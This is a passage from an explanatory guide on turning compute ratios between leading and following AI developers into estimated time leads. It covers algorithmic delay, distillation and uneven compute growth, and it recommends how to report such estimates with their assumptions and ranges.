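change in T ≈ (d − T) / (g + a) · change in a

The effect shrinks as the delay d approaches T and disappears when they are equal. For a tenfold compute ratio, with compute growing 4.5x a year, the 2024 interval for algorithmic progress gives a lead of 8.2 to 13.2 months with no delay and 11.6 to 14.9 months with a six-month delay. Knowing the delay would narrow the range even without better measurements of algorithmic progress.

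Distillation has the opposite effect, making a hundredfold ratio worth more relative to a tenfold one. If training on the leader's outputs gives the follower a threefold gain at any ratio, a tenfold ratio is worth 5.6 months and a hundredfold one 16.2, almost three times as much. Uneven growth in compute also changes the proportion, because a larger ratio reaches further back in time. If the leader's compute grew 2x in the last year and 4x a year before that, a tenfold ratio is worth 25.9 months at the raw rate and a hundredfold one 45.9, or 1.8 times as much (arithmetic).

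### How to report a converted lead

A reader can check a converted lead, or redo it with other assumptions, if the writer supplies four things:

1. **The ratio.** Say what it counts, such as largest training runs or national chip stocks, and give the date and the uncertainty.
2. **The growth rate.** Use the rate for the same quantity, and name the source and the years it covers.
3. **The assumption about algorithms.** Say whether the follower's algorithms are as good as the leader's, a fixed number of months behind, or as old as its compute. If the rate is a catch-up rate, say so, and do not correct it again for distillation.
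4. **A range.** Say which uncertainties it includes and at what confidence level, and whether the figure is a time lead or a catch-up time.

Results that rest on different assumptions about algorithms should be reported separately. The raw rate gives a lead of 18.4 months and the effective rate gives 10.6. Their average, 14.5 months, is the lead over a follower that gets new algorithms about nine months late. A writer who thinks the delay is nine months should say so, because readers cannot work it out from the average.

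Whole months are precise enough for the estimate. Changing the assumed compute growth from 4.5x to 4.6x a year moves the raw result for a tenfold ratio by 0.3 months, and nobody knows the growth rate that accurately.

For a hypothetical pair of developers, a complete statement could read: "The leader's largest training run used ten times as much compute as the follower's. If frontier training compute grows 4.5x a year, algorithms improve 2.7x a year and the follower has the leader's algorithms, the leader is 11 months ahead. Uncertainty in the two growth rates gives a 95% range of 8 to 13 months. If the follower's algorithms are as old as its compute, the lead is 18 months."
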